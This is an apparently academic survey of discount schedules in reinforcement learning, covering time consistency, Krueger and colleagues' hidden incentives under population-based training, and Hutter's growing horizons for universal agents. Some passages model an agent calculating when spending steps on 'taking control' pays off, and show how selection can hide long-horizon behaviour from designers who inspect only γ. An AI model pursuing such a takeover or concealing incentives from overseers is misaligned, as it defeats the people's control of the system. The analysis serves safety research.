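An agent that has tried B ten times has an 18% chance of having seen the room open at least once. In that case it estimates the probability at 10% or more, values B at 9.9 or more, and wrongly chooses it. Planning with γ = 0.9 protects the same agent from a lucky observation, because the room is then worth only 9 and the agent will choose B only if the room opened in at least six of the ten tries.

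It can also cause a mistake. If the true chance of opening the room were 20%, B would be worth about 20 at γ = 0.99, but an agent planning with γ = 0.9 would almost always choose A.

At γ = 0.8, the room is worth 4 even if B is certain to open it, so the agent chooses A whatever the data show. Jiang and colleagues use this effect to measure the complexity of the planning problem. They hold the rewards fixed and count the policies that would be best in at least one possible world. At γ = 0 there is only one, apart from ties, because the agent takes the largest immediate reward regardless of where its actions lead. The count grows with γ, and with more policies to choose from, the agent can more easily pick a bad one because of errors in the data.

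Their main result is an upper limit on the return an agent loses by planning with a lower γ in an estimated world. The limit has two parts:

- The loss from undervaluing later rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, this is at most 1/(1−γ*) − 1/(1−γ), where γ* is the discount factor the designer cares about. It shrinks as γ rises towards γ*.
- The loss from errors in the estimated world. This grows with γ and disappears as the amount of data increases.

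With little data, the best γ is usually an intermediate value, and it moves towards γ* as data accumulate. The limit is too loose for a designer to use in choosing γ. For γ* = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, its first part alone is 90, when the highest possible return is 100.

Simulations support the general pattern. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments on randomly generated worlds, with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. Intermediate values worked best, and the best value rose as the agent received more data. *POMRL* (2022) also reports that the best discount factor rises with the number of observations.

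#### Discounting as a penalty

Amit and colleagues proved that lowering γ is equivalent to penalizing large value estimates in agents that learn values directly, without first estimating how the world works. The penalty on a state is its estimated value squared, multiplied by (γ* − γ)/(2γ). For γ* = 0.99, lowering γ to 0.9 gives a multiplier of 0.05, and lowering it to 0.5 gives 0.49. The penalty is also weighted by how often the state appears in the data, which is why a lower γ helps less when the data are uneven.

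Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and scored them on total undiscounted reward. With the full 200,000 steps, a γ of about 0.99 worked best, and with fewer steps, lower values generally did better. The results varied widely between tasks, so they recommend searching for a suitable γ for each one. In their small grid worlds, an ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters helped about as much as a lower γ. That penalty has nothing to do with time, which suggests that the lower γ helped mainly by regularizing the estimates.

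The same effect can mislead an observer who tries to infer an agent's horizon from its behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program uses demonstrations by an expert to infer what reward the expert seems to be pursuing. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that assuming a horizon shorter than the true one often gives more accurate results when there are few demonstrations. They recommend learning the horizon together with the reward, but the horizon that works best may be shorter than the expert's.

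#### Planners that simulate the future

Some agents do look ahead explicitly, using a learned model to simulate the results of their next few actions. Their planning horizon is the number of steps they simulate, which designers can change without altering γ or retraining the agent. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an experiment that made such a change to a planner that normally simulates six steps. Longer simulations took more time but did not consistently improve its results, because prediction errors build up from step to step.

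Six steps can be enough for the planner because it replans after every action, using its latest observation. DreamerV3, another system discussed in *HaM-World*, simulates future steps during training but not when it acts. Its behaviour can still reflect later rewards because training has already shaped its choices.

### A learner with discount factor zero

Setting γ to zero is the extreme form of the short-horizon approach to safety, since an agent that values only its current reward has no reason to invest in later ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this works.

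Krueger and colleagues were concerned about systems that can improve their results by changing the people they serve. A news service might train a program to predict which articles its users will click on. The program could become more accurate by learning to predict better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Driving users away improves accuracy only later, so a program that optimizes only its current accuracy should not learn to do it. The researchers call an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there.

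To see when such an incentive stays hidden, they built a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The table gives the agent's reward at each step.

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting raises its current reward by 1/2 but lowers its next reward by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −1/2. An exponential discounter that calculates its return exactly therefore cooperates if γ is above 1/2. With γ = 0 it should always defect, which is what the designers want here because it means the agent is ignoring the future.

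The learner had a single adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. A standard learning rule changed that number using only the reward at the current step. Trained this way, the learner almost never learned to cooperate.

#### Selecting among learners

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and selects among them. They used population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. After a fixed number of steps, it ranks the learners by their latest reward and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each copy keeps what the original has learned and starts with its settings, which are then changed slightly at random. Every learner keeps γ = 0 throughout.

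With large populations and frequent selection, the learners often cooperated more than they defected. Krueger and colleagues plot the rates for populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. More frequent selection gave the outer loop more chances to act, and a larger population was more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy.

Within each learner, the learning rule compares actions at the current step and favours defection. But the outer loop compares learners, and it copies those that have settled into cooperation because they earn 0, while those that have settled into defection earn −1/2. A cooperator that switches to defection earns 1/2 for one step and −1/2 from then on.

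Krueger and colleagues identified two ways this can happen and tested each separately. The first is that the outer loop may add up rewards over a longer period than the learner does. They replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the learner's total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. With T = 2, for example, the total includes the 1/2 that the learner loses by cooperating at the first step and the 1 that it gains at the second. Setting γ to zero inside the learner does not remove the later reward from the outer loop's total.

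The other way works without a longer period, since population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards at any given moment, even though cooperating lowers the current reward.

To check that this correlation could be enough, Krueger and colleagues removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which here kept a running average of the reward after each action. If the previous action had been cooperation as often as defection, the average would be 0 for defection and −1/2 for cooperation. But the learner usually repeated its last action, which pulled the averages towards −1/2 for defection and 0 for cooperation. In 10 of 30 runs, it ended up cooperating most of the time.

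Correlation alone can produce this behaviour, but in this experiment it did so only from a special starting point. Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous action to cooperation. Without these conditions, it always learned to defect.

None of these learners calculates a future reward. They act as if the next step mattered because the process that shaped them selected for this behaviour. A designer who inspected only the learner's objective would find γ = 0 and might wrongly conclude that the system could not give up present reward for later reward.

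#### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated the news service, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who saw articles they liked became more likely to return. The program learned only to predict clicks. In the runs with an outer loop, population-based training compared 20 copies of the program every ten steps and selected the most accurate.

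Selection made the programs accurate sooner. It also made the users' interests change more, and made both their interests and the mix of users change faster. Some change would have happened without selection, because Krueger and colleagues had built it into the simulation. The extra change appeared only in programs with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a program had to be fairly accurate before selection could favour this strategy. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality", so it is evidence that the mechanism can work, but little evidence of how strong it is in real services.

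People can also act as an outer loop. While training OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues adjusted settings including γ, kept the changes that worked and reversed others. They tracked its progress with a skill rating based on wins and losses, in which a win after 45 minutes counts as much as one after 20. Although the discounted return determined each update to the network, they chose which changes to keep partly on the basis of undiscounted results. This may have favoured longer-term play than γ alone would suggest, but they did not test for it.

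#### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. When a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. The cooperating learner's own reward doesn't improve, so the outer loop is less likely to copy it. This works fully only if there are more copies than steps between selections. Otherwise, before the outer loop compares results, a learner can return to an environment it has already influenced.

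In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It also stopped the Q-learning agents from cooperating most of the time. It was less effective with ten learners and selection after every step, and cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time in that setting.

Swapping failed in the simulated news service. The users changed about as much as before, and when there was no outer loop, swapping mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies become different as their users change, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. The method also assumes that the copies do not affect one another, which would be hard to arrange for a real news service whose users talk to each other.

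## An agent that postpones for ever: Lattimore and Hutter's theorem

OpenAI Five and the learner with γ = 0 did not behave as their discount factors implied, because training shaped their behaviour in other ways. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that needs no training, since it knows its environment completely and calculates its return without error. But its discount schedule makes it change its plan at every step, so it earns nothing.

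### The stopping problem

At each step the agent can stop or continue. Stopping at step t gives a reward of t/(t+1), which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3. Continuing gives no reward, and the agent receives nothing more after it stops.

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the present step and the next one, and no weight to anything later. At step 1, stopping would give a reward of 1/2 and stopping at step 2 would give 2/3, so the agent continues, planning to stop at step 2. At step 2, its window has moved forward to include step 3, where stopping would give 3/4, so it continues again. Stopping one step later would always give a slightly higher reward, so the agent never stops and its total reward is zero.

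A longer window doesn't help. If the agent gives equal weight to the present step and the next 99, the largest reward in its window is always the last. At step 1 it plans to stop at step 100, for a reward of 100/101. At step 2 it plans to stop at step 101, and the planned stop stays 99 steps away for ever. Among agents of this kind, only one with a one-step window earns anything, because it compares 1/2 with nothing and stops at once.

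An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 stops at step 3 and receives 3/4. The table gives the value of each plan at the first three steps.

| Plan | Reward | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 | Value at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at step 1 | 1/2 | 0.500 | – | – |
| Stop at step 2 | 2/3 | 0.600 | 0.667 | – |
| Stop at step 3 | 3/4 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
| Stop at step 4 | 4/5 | 0.583 | 0.648 | 0.720 |
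| Stop at step 5 | 5/6 | 0.547 | 0.608 | 0.675 |

Moving one column to the right divides every remaining value by 0.9, so the same plan still has the highest value. More patient agents wait longer, but any agent with γ below 1 eventually stops, because at step t waiting one more step is better only if γ is greater than 1 − 1/(t+1)². An agent with γ = 0.999 stops at step 31, and one with γ below 3/4 stops at once.

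An agent with a fixed lifetime of 100 steps gives equal weight to every step up to step 100 and none to later ones. At step 1 it has the same weights, and therefore the same plan, as the agent with the 100-step window, but it carries the plan out and collects 100/101, while the other collects nothing. Any measure of the effective horizon at step 1 gives the same value for both agents. They act differently because the window moves forward at each step, while the lifetime still ends at step 100.

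### Which schedules are time-consistent

Lattimore and Hutter's main theorem gives the exact relation. As before, d(k,t) is the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The schedule is time-consistent if and only if, for every step k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

d(k,t) = α(k) × d(1,t) for every date t from k onward

At each age, the weights on the remaining dates must therefore be a positive multiple of the first age's weights on those dates, and the multiple can differ between ages. This condition defines a fixed-date schedule, so the time-consistent schedules are exactly the fixed-date ones. The weights don't have to shrink with time, and the environment can involve chance.

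One direction of the proof is short because, in any environment, multiplying all the remaining weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the agent ranks its policies, so the best ones stay the same.

To prove the other direction, Lattimore and Hutter take a schedule that breaks the rule and construct an environment in which the agent changes its mind. If some date has positive weight at step 1 and zero weight at step k, or the reverse, they offer a choice between a reward of 1 at that date and no reward. The agent wants the reward at one step and is indifferent at the other, so its best policies at the two steps differ.

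If the same dates count at both steps, there must be two dates whose relative weight has changed. Suppose the later date has 0.9 times the weight of the earlier one at step 1, but only 0.5 times at step k. Lattimore and Hutter take the midpoint of these ratios, 0.7, and make the agent choose at step k between a reward of 0.7 at the earlier date and a reward of 1 at the later date. At step 1 the agent plans to wait, because 0.9 is more than 0.7, but at step k it takes the earlier reward, because 0.5 is less than 0.7.

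The hyperbolic agent that gave up a reward of 1.5 for a reward of 1 reversed its preference in this way. The ratio of the rewards, 2/3, lies between the ratios of neighbouring weights, which are 11/12 at ten steps and 1/2 at zero.

For each inconsistent schedule, the proof only has to give one environment in which the agent does badly, and the agent may do well in others. For example, a hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 stops at once in the stopping problem, because waiting a step halves the weight of the reward and increases its size by at most a third.

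#### Strotz's result

The theorem leads quickly to the result that Robert Strotz had proved for sliding schedules. Let w(n) be the weight of a reward n steps away. A reward that is n + 1 steps away at step 1 is n steps away at step 2. For the schedule to be time-consistent, the weights at step 2 must be a fixed multiple α of the weights at step 1, which means

w(n) = α × w(n+1) for every n

Each extra step of delay therefore divides the weight by α, so w(n) = w(0)/αⁿ. These are exponential weights with γ = 1/α. Lattimore and Hutter keep all weights between 0 and 1, so γ cannot be above 1. There is no discounting when γ = 1.

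Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, derived the result differently. He considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of goods over a period of continuous time. Under the best plan, the discounted value of a little extra consumption is the same at every date. When the person plans again later, the discount weights start from the new date, and the old plan is still the best only if the weights fall at a constant percentage rate, which Strotz called the harmony case.

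Strotz also allowed weights to depend on the date. He might look forward to champagne next 26 September because it is his birthday, and the importance of a birthday doesn't change as the day approaches.

#### Six schedules compared

The table applies the theorem to the common schedules and shows what each agent does in the stopping problem.

| Schedule | Weights at a later step, compared with step 1 | Time-consistent? | Stopping problem |
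|---|---|---|---|
| Constant horizon of 100 steps | Dates after step 100 gain weight | no | never stops |
| Fixed lifetime of 100 steps | unchanged | yes | stops at step 100 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | all multiplied by the same number | yes | stops at step 3 |
| Power, 1/t² | unchanged | yes | stops at step 1 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | nearer dates gain proportionally more | no | stops at step 1 |
| Undiscounted | unchanged | yes | has no best plan |

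In the power schedule, t is the date counted from the agent's first step, and the exponent can be any number above 1. The agent's effective horizon grows over time, but the relative weights of any two dates never change.

The undiscounted agent shows that consistency alone doesn't prevent endless postponement. Its weights never change, but whichever step it plans to stop at, stopping one step later would give a larger reward, so it can postpone for ever without reversing a preference. Lattimore and Hutter exclude such cases by assuming that the value to the agent of the rewards still available after step t approaches zero as t increases. Any schedule whose weights have a finite sum meets this condition in every environment. An undiscounted agent meets it only if the environment's rewards shrink towards zero.

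Some researchers still favour leaving out the discount schedule. Lattimore and Hutter report an argument by Shane Legg and Hutter that the environment's rewards can reflect both the risk of waiting and a preference for early rewards. They call this approach elegant, but point out that a discount schedule lets designers directly adjust how short-sighted an agent is.

### Schedules that are almost consistent

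Rounding the weights or cutting off a planner's calculations after a certain number of steps can make a consistent schedule slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem shows that the resulting loss is limited.

The theorem measures the damage as regret. This is the return from the best plan at step 1 minus the return from what the agent actually does, with both returns using the weights of step 1. The distance between the weights at two successive steps is the sum, over all the dates still to come, of the absolute differences between them. The theorem then states that

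regret ≤ ε + (distance from step 1 to step 2) + … + (distance from step t − 1 to step t)

Here t is the first step for which the total reward from t onward is worth at most ε to the agent at step 1, whatever policy it follows.

Lattimore and Hutter bound the agent's loss from one change of weights at a time. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving from the weights of step 1 to those of step 2 can alter the comparison between two reward streams by at most the distance between the weights. The new plan is at least as good as the old one by the new weights, so by the step-1 weights it is worse by at most that distance. They repeat the argument for each later change up to step t, after which the agent can lose no more than ε.

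The bound depends on how one scales the weights. Exponential weights written as γ^(t−k) start again from 1 at every step, and the distance between the weights at successive steps is always 1, even though the agent never changes its plan. If they are written as γ^t, the distance is zero. Scaling doesn't affect behaviour, so the form with the smallest distances gives the most informative bound.

With a suitable scale, rounding errors are harmless. If an agent has γ = 0.99 and gives the first step a weight of 1, its highest possible return is 100. Even if rounding can shift each weight by one part in ten million, in a different direction at every step, the distances add up to at most about 0.002.

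The theorem guarantees almost nothing for the agent that never stops. With a window of two steps, the distance between successive weights is 1 and the bound on regret is 2, which is the most any policy could earn in those two steps. The actual regret is 2/3.

#### When the bound is nearly exact

Lattimore and Hutter also constructed a case in which the regret almost equals the bound. Their agent gives no weight to the present step and full weight to every later step before a deadline. At each step it can move on for no reward or turn off onto a path with a reward of almost 1 per step from then on. Each step it waits before turning off raises that reward very slightly.

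The agent at step 1 plans to turn off at step 2. But at step 2, the reward it would lose by waiting has no weight, so it prefers the slightly better path at step 3. It keeps moving on until the deadline, when it gets a tiny reward on a date that had no weight at step 1. If 100 steps had weight at the start, the regret is almost 100 and the bound is only slightly more than 100. No proof could lower the bound much without further assumptions about the schedule or the environment.

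*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gave the first version of the theorem, with a weaker bound that included an extra term for the distance between the weights at step 1 and those at step t.

#### Cutting off the calculation

A planner that looks only N steps ahead sets the weights beyond that depth to zero. At each new step, it includes one more date. This makes the schedule inconsistent, but the schedules used at successive steps differ only by the weight of the newly included date.

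The weights here are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, so with γ = 0.9 the highest possible return is about 9. If the planner looks 50 steps ahead, the weights beyond that horizon add up to about 0.05, so the regret is less than 0.6% of the highest possible return. Looking 20 steps ahead gives a much weaker bound of about 1. With γ = 0.99, the planner needs to look a little over 500 steps ahead to keep the regret below 0.6%.

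According to Lattimore and Hutter, researchers already knew that a deep enough search causes little error in a single decision. With their example, they add that the errors don't build up badly over a long series of decisions.

Whether an agent with a limited planning window ever stops depends on how it weights the steps inside that window. In the stopping problem, the planner with γ = 0.9 and a depth of 50 stops at step 3, just as it would without a cut-off. An agent that weights the same 50 steps equally never stops, because each new date that enters its window counts in full. The discounting planner gives a new date only about 0.005 times the weight of the present step.

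Constant horizons are common, particularly in programs that play two-player games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter write that serious inconsistency "seems rare" in such programs, presumably because few games have rewards like those in the stopping problem. They offer no data, but the explanation is plausible for a game like chess, where a win later is worth no more than a win now. A program that counts both as 1 has no reason to prefer delay, though it might still put off a win if it breaks ties badly.

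### Is consistency a demand of rationality?

The stopping problem makes inconsistency look irrational. At every step, stopping immediately is better by the agent's own discount weights than the zero reward it ends up with, so postponing doesn't serve the interests of one moment at the expense of another.

A trader could also exploit the hyperbolic agent that changed its mind about the reward of 1.5. Suppose the agent holds a claim to a reward of 1 in ten steps. It would pay a fee of 0.01 to exchange this for a claim to 1.5 in eleven steps, and ten steps later it would pay 0.1 to reverse the exchange. It would then hold its original claim, having paid two fees. Such a series of trades is called a Dutch book. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) lists vulnerability to Dutch books among the problems that changing tastes create.

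Both losses occur only because the agent mispredicts its own later choices. If the hyperbolic agent foresaw the second exchange, it would refuse to pay for the first. An agent with a two-step window that correctly predicted its later choices would stop at step 1 or step 2, even with the same weights. The examples are therefore strong evidence against planning on a false prediction, but much weaker evidence against the weights themselves.

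#### Changing weights as changing preferences

Strotz made the same distinction. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose present and future wishes conflict, provided the person takes the conflict into account. In his view, someone who drops yesterday's plan is a different person with a new discount function, and has no obvious duty to obey the old one.

Strotz compared the situation to brothers who share the yearly income from an estate. The oldest decides how to divide it, and each year he dies and the next oldest takes over. Each brother may favour different relatives. If the new head of the family changes the division, nobody would call the family irrational, as they might a confused person, because the brothers simply disagree. He concluded that asking what an individual "really" wants over a lifetime raises the same difficulties as comparing the well-being of different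 people.

The analogy is less convincing for the agent that never stops. Brothers with conflicting interests can each gain something from their turn in charge, but the agent gains nothing from any of its choices. Strotz would still fault this agent too, because it ignores what it will do next.

#### Koopmans's stationarity axiom

Another approach starts from axioms, which are conditions that reasonable preferences should supposedly meet. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple axioms about plans for an infinite future imply a preference for good things sooner, at least for broad classes of plans. One of these axioms is stationarity, which Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, define as the condition that if two plans begin with the same outcome, dropping that outcome and moving everything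 else one period earlier doesn't change which plan is better.

If an agent adds up weighted rewards, stationarity requires the weights to fall by the same factor at every step. The agent must choose between rewards in the second and third periods as it would between the same rewards in the first and second, so the ratio between neighbouring weights must be the same in both cases. Hyperbolic weights violate stationarity because this ratio changes as the rewards get further away.

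Stationarity differs from consistency over time because it concerns two choices that the agent makes at the same moment. Millner and Heal (2018) separate three properties. An agent is consistent if it keeps to its plans, and stationary if shifting all the options in time leaves its present ranking unchanged. It is time-invariant if it ranks options by their delays in the same way at every age, as it does with a sliding schedule. Any two imply the third, but an agent can have just one.

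| Schedule | Consistent | Stationary | Time-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, constant γ | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed lifetime | yes | no | no |
| Exponential, but γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 at step 10 | no | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic | no | no | yes |

An argument for consistency therefore supports exponential discounting only if the agent must also have the same outlook at every age. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in a blog post, *Time consistency and stationarity*, that consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none. In his example, someone's preferences about having wine on day 10 violate stationarity, but the person and their future self don't disagree about what should happen on that day.

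Experiments with people also show that time consistency and stationarity are different properties. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) had people choose at different times between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. At least half were consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent people had stationary preferences. The preferences of this last group must have changed with the date, so a hyperbolic schedule applied unchanged from each new date cannot explain their behaviour.

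#### Discount factors that depend on the state

Some axioms require consistency but not a constant discount factor. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes seven axioms for a rational agent whose actions have uncertain results. Four are standard conditions for ranking gambles. Another, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank its future plans in the same way just before and just after it takes an action. Pitis proves that the value of taking an action and then following a plan must have the form

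value = (immediate reward) + Γ × (expected value of the plan from the next state)

The multiplier Γ works like a discount factor, but it can depend on the agent's current state and action. It can even be greater than 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

Such an agent can have very irregular weights without reversing its preferences. Suppose the multipliers for the next three steps are 0.9, 1.1 and 0.5. Rewards one, two and three steps away then have weights of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.495. One step later, the weights of the same rewards are 1, 1.1 and 0.55. Each is the old weight divided by 0.9, so the agent ranks its remaining options as before.

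To show why a varying multiplier is needed, Pitis describes an agent that walks for ever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the high path is worth 50, staying on the middle path 0 and staying on the low path 100. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns values to several routes that involve jumping. If a model with γ = 0.9 has one state for each path and matches the values of the low path and these routes, it gives the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20. Both values are wrong, and they rank the middle path above the high one. No other fixed discount factor below 1 solves the problem, although Pitis's original values satisfy all seven axioms.

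The difference disappears for an agent that always finds the best plan. Pitis uses the same construction as Turner and colleagues to prove that any fixed γ below 1 can reproduce the best policy and its value if the designer adjusts the rewards. The adjusted rewards may still rank inferior plans wrongly, which matters when an agent can't find the best one. State-dependent discounting also has practical uses, as in the recent AdaGamma method of Wang and colleagues.

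Pitis's theorem separates consistency from constant discounting, but it can't show that rationality demands consistency, because consistency is one of its axioms. Someone who accepts Strotz's view would reject that axiom. Pitis defends the axioms partly by arguing that, without strong assumptions about preferences, an observer could infer little about an agent's future behaviour from its past. This is a good reason to build agents with stable preferences, but it doesn't show that an agent without them is making a mistake.

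Lattimore and Hutter accept that inconsistent behaviour can be a rational consequence of an agent's discounting, and call an agent irrational only when it ignores an inconsistency it knows about. They still advise designers to choose consistent discount schedules, partly because an agent that plans around its future choices may find several stable policies with no clear way to choose between them.

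## Universal agents that look further ahead as they age

Under Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, a consistent agent must weight rewards by their date, but the designer can still choose among many sets of weights. Hutter recommends weights that make an agent more far-sighted as it ages, without ever giving it a reason to abandon a plan. The choice matters most for an agent that must learn about its environment, because a discovery brings reward only later.

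Much of this theory concerns universal agents, which are meant to do well in any environment rather than at one task. The best known is AIXI, an idealised agent that starts with a list of possible environments and a probability for each. It updates the probabilities as it sees the results of its actions, and always takes the action with the highest expected return. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* describes a version whose list contains every environment that a computer program can describe, with higher starting probabilities for those with shorter programs. No computer can carry out AIXI's calculations exactly. Its counterpart AIμ already knows the true environment, μ, so the difference between the two agents' results is how much return AIXI loses by having to learn.

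### A horizon proportional to age

Hutter favours a quadratic schedule, in which a reward at date t has the weight 1/(t(t+1)). Each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t+1), so in the sum of all weights from step k onward, everything cancels except 1/k. The weights from step 2k onward sum to 1/(2k), half as much, so an agent of age k has a half-weight horizon of exactly k steps.

The quadratic schedule is close to a case of power discounting, which gives a reward at date t the weight t^(−β). The exponent β must be above 1 for the weights to have a finite sum. When the agent's age k is large, its half-weight horizon is about (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1) × k. This equals the agent's age when β is 2, three times its age when β is 1.5, and 1,023 times its age when β is 1.1.

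The table applies Hutter's formulas to agents of two ages. The figures for the last two schedules are approximate.

| Schedule | Weight at date t | Half-weight horizon at age k | At age 10 | At age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 2,000 steps | 1 until step 2,000, then 0 | half the remaining lifetime | 996 | 501 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 0.99^t | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t+1)) | k | 10 | 1,000 |
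| Power, β = 1.5 | t^(−1.5) | 3k | 30 | 3,000 |
| Harmonic | 1/(t ln² t) | k² | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Hutter points out that a designer can't get the same effect consistently by raising γ as the agent ages, since a change in γ can reverse the agent's preferences. The quadratic schedule avoids this because it fixes the weight of every date from the start. The weight at date t + 1 is t/(t+2) times the weight at date t. This ratio acts as the discount factor for that step, and it rises from 1/3 at date 1 to 0.98 at date 100 and 0.998 at date 1,000. A newly started agent already applies the factor of 0.98 between dates 100 and 101, so its relative weighting of those dates doesn't change when it reaches them.

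The break-even delay also grows with age. With power weights, an agent of age k prefers a reward R after n steps to a reward r now if

n < k × ((R/r)^(1/β) − 1)

For β = 2 and a reward a thousand times larger, the power agent's longest wait is about 31 times its age. It will wait up to 306 steps at age 10 and about 30,600 at age 1,000, while an exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 will wait up to 687 steps at any age. Making the reward a hundred times larger multiplies the power agent's longest wait by roughly ten, but adds only 458 steps to the exponential agent's.

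Hutter favors power discounting mainly because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance. An exponential discounter needs a γ that suits the task, and for every fixed horizon there is some task that requires a longer one. Hutter also finds a horizon that grows with age natural, since people aged k years seldom plan more than about k years ahead.

The same property undermines short horizons as a safety measure. Suppose again that an agent earns u per step from its normal work, but could spend n unrewarded steps taking control and then earn the maximum of 1 per step for ever. With quadratic weights, the takeover is worthwhile at age k if n is less than k × (1/u − 1). An agent that earns 0.9 per step would spend up to 111 steps taking control at age 1,000, but more than 111,000 at age one million. Testing a young agent would therefore reveal little about how long a takeover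 it would attempt later.

### Why learning calls for a growing horizon

The standard test case for exploration is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms whose payouts it doesn't know. Hutter notes that for any discount factor γ below 1, an agent that calculates its expected return perfectly can settle forever on an inferior arm.

An example with two arms shows why. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns a 5% probability to the better case. One pull of B would reveal which case is true. The agent loses an expected 0.45 on that pull, since it gives up 0.5 for an expected 0.05. If B turns out to be good, the agent gains an extra 0.5 at every later step.

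At γ = 0.9, the later steps have a total weight of 9. The expected gain from trying B is 5% of 0.5 × 9, or 0.225, which is less than the immediate reward the agent would give up. The agent therefore pulls A, learns nothing about B, and faces the same calculation at the next step. If B is the good arm, the agent loses half of the available reward at every step for the rest of its existence, even though each choice is optimal given its beliefs and γ = 0.9.

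A higher γ lowers the threshold without removing it. The agent tries B if B's probability of being good is above (1−γ)/(2−γ), which is 9% at γ = 0.9 and just under 1% at γ = 0.99. An agent with γ = 0.99 would try B in this example but not an arm with a 0.5% chance of being good.

With quadratic weights, the agent eventually tries any arm of this kind. At age k, the later steps together have k times the weight of the present one, so information becomes more valuable as the agent ages. At step 19, pulling B once becomes better than never trying it, but waiting longer is better than either. The agent's best plan at step 1 is to try B at step 36 or 37, which are equally good, and it follows this plan.

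Hutter proved a much more general result about policies he calls self-optimizing. In every environment on the agent's list, the long-run value of such a policy approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. For some lists, no such policy exists. But whenever one does, an agent that maximises its expected return over the list, as AIXI does, is self-optimizing too.

The core of the proof is an averaging argument. Suppose another policy falls short of the best possible value by 0.0001 on average, with environments weighted by their probabilities. The maximising agent does at least as well on that average. Its shortfall in the true environment can be larger, but if that environment has a probability of 1%, the shortfall is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. As the other policy's average shortfall goes to zero, so does the maximising agent's shortfall in the true environment.

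For discounted rewards, Hutter applies this result to environments where the agent can always get from any situation to any other, provided its effective horizon grows without limit. Bandits are one such class of environments. The horizon grows without limit under quadratic discounting, but not under exponential discounting, whatever the value of γ.

The requirement on environments is severely restrictive. Hutter notes that the real world doesn't satisfy it, since some events, such as losing an arm, are irreversible. The horizon is also only one factor in how well AIXI learns. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that an unlucky or hostile choice of the starting probabilities makes AIXI misbehave drastically.

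#### Agents without a model of the environment

Like most universal agents, AIXI maintains explicit models of its environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent without such models. AIQI predicts its return over the next H steps for each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random to keep learning. Kim and Lee prove that its value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible if its set of hypotheses includes the true pattern of its own returns.

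The main proof assumes exponential discounting, and its requirements become stricter as γ rises. When γ is 0.9, the theorem needs an H of 66 steps and allows a random action on at most one step in 1,000 to guarantee a result within 0.1 of the best value, on a scale from 0 to 1. When γ is 0.99, the same guarantee needs an H of 917 steps and allows a random action on at most one step in 10,000.

Kim and Lee extend the theorem to other time-consistent schedules, but only if each weight is eventually less than some fixed fraction of the one before. This condition keeps the effective horizon below a fixed limit throughout the agent's life. Quadratic and power schedules fail it because the ratio between successive weights approaches 1. The restriction fits the way AIQI learns, since AIQI has to wait H steps to find out what a return was, and no fixed H is long enough if the horizon keeps growing.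 The theorem therefore excludes the schedules that Hutter recommends for learning agents.

### Average reward instead of discounting

A designer could also avoid choosing a discount schedule by judging the agent on its average reward per step. For a known lifetime, this is the same as judging it on total reward, which Hutter calls the simplest reasonable measure of performance. It weights every step equally and requires no γ. Legg and Hutter's proposal to omit the discount schedule is appealing for similar reasons.

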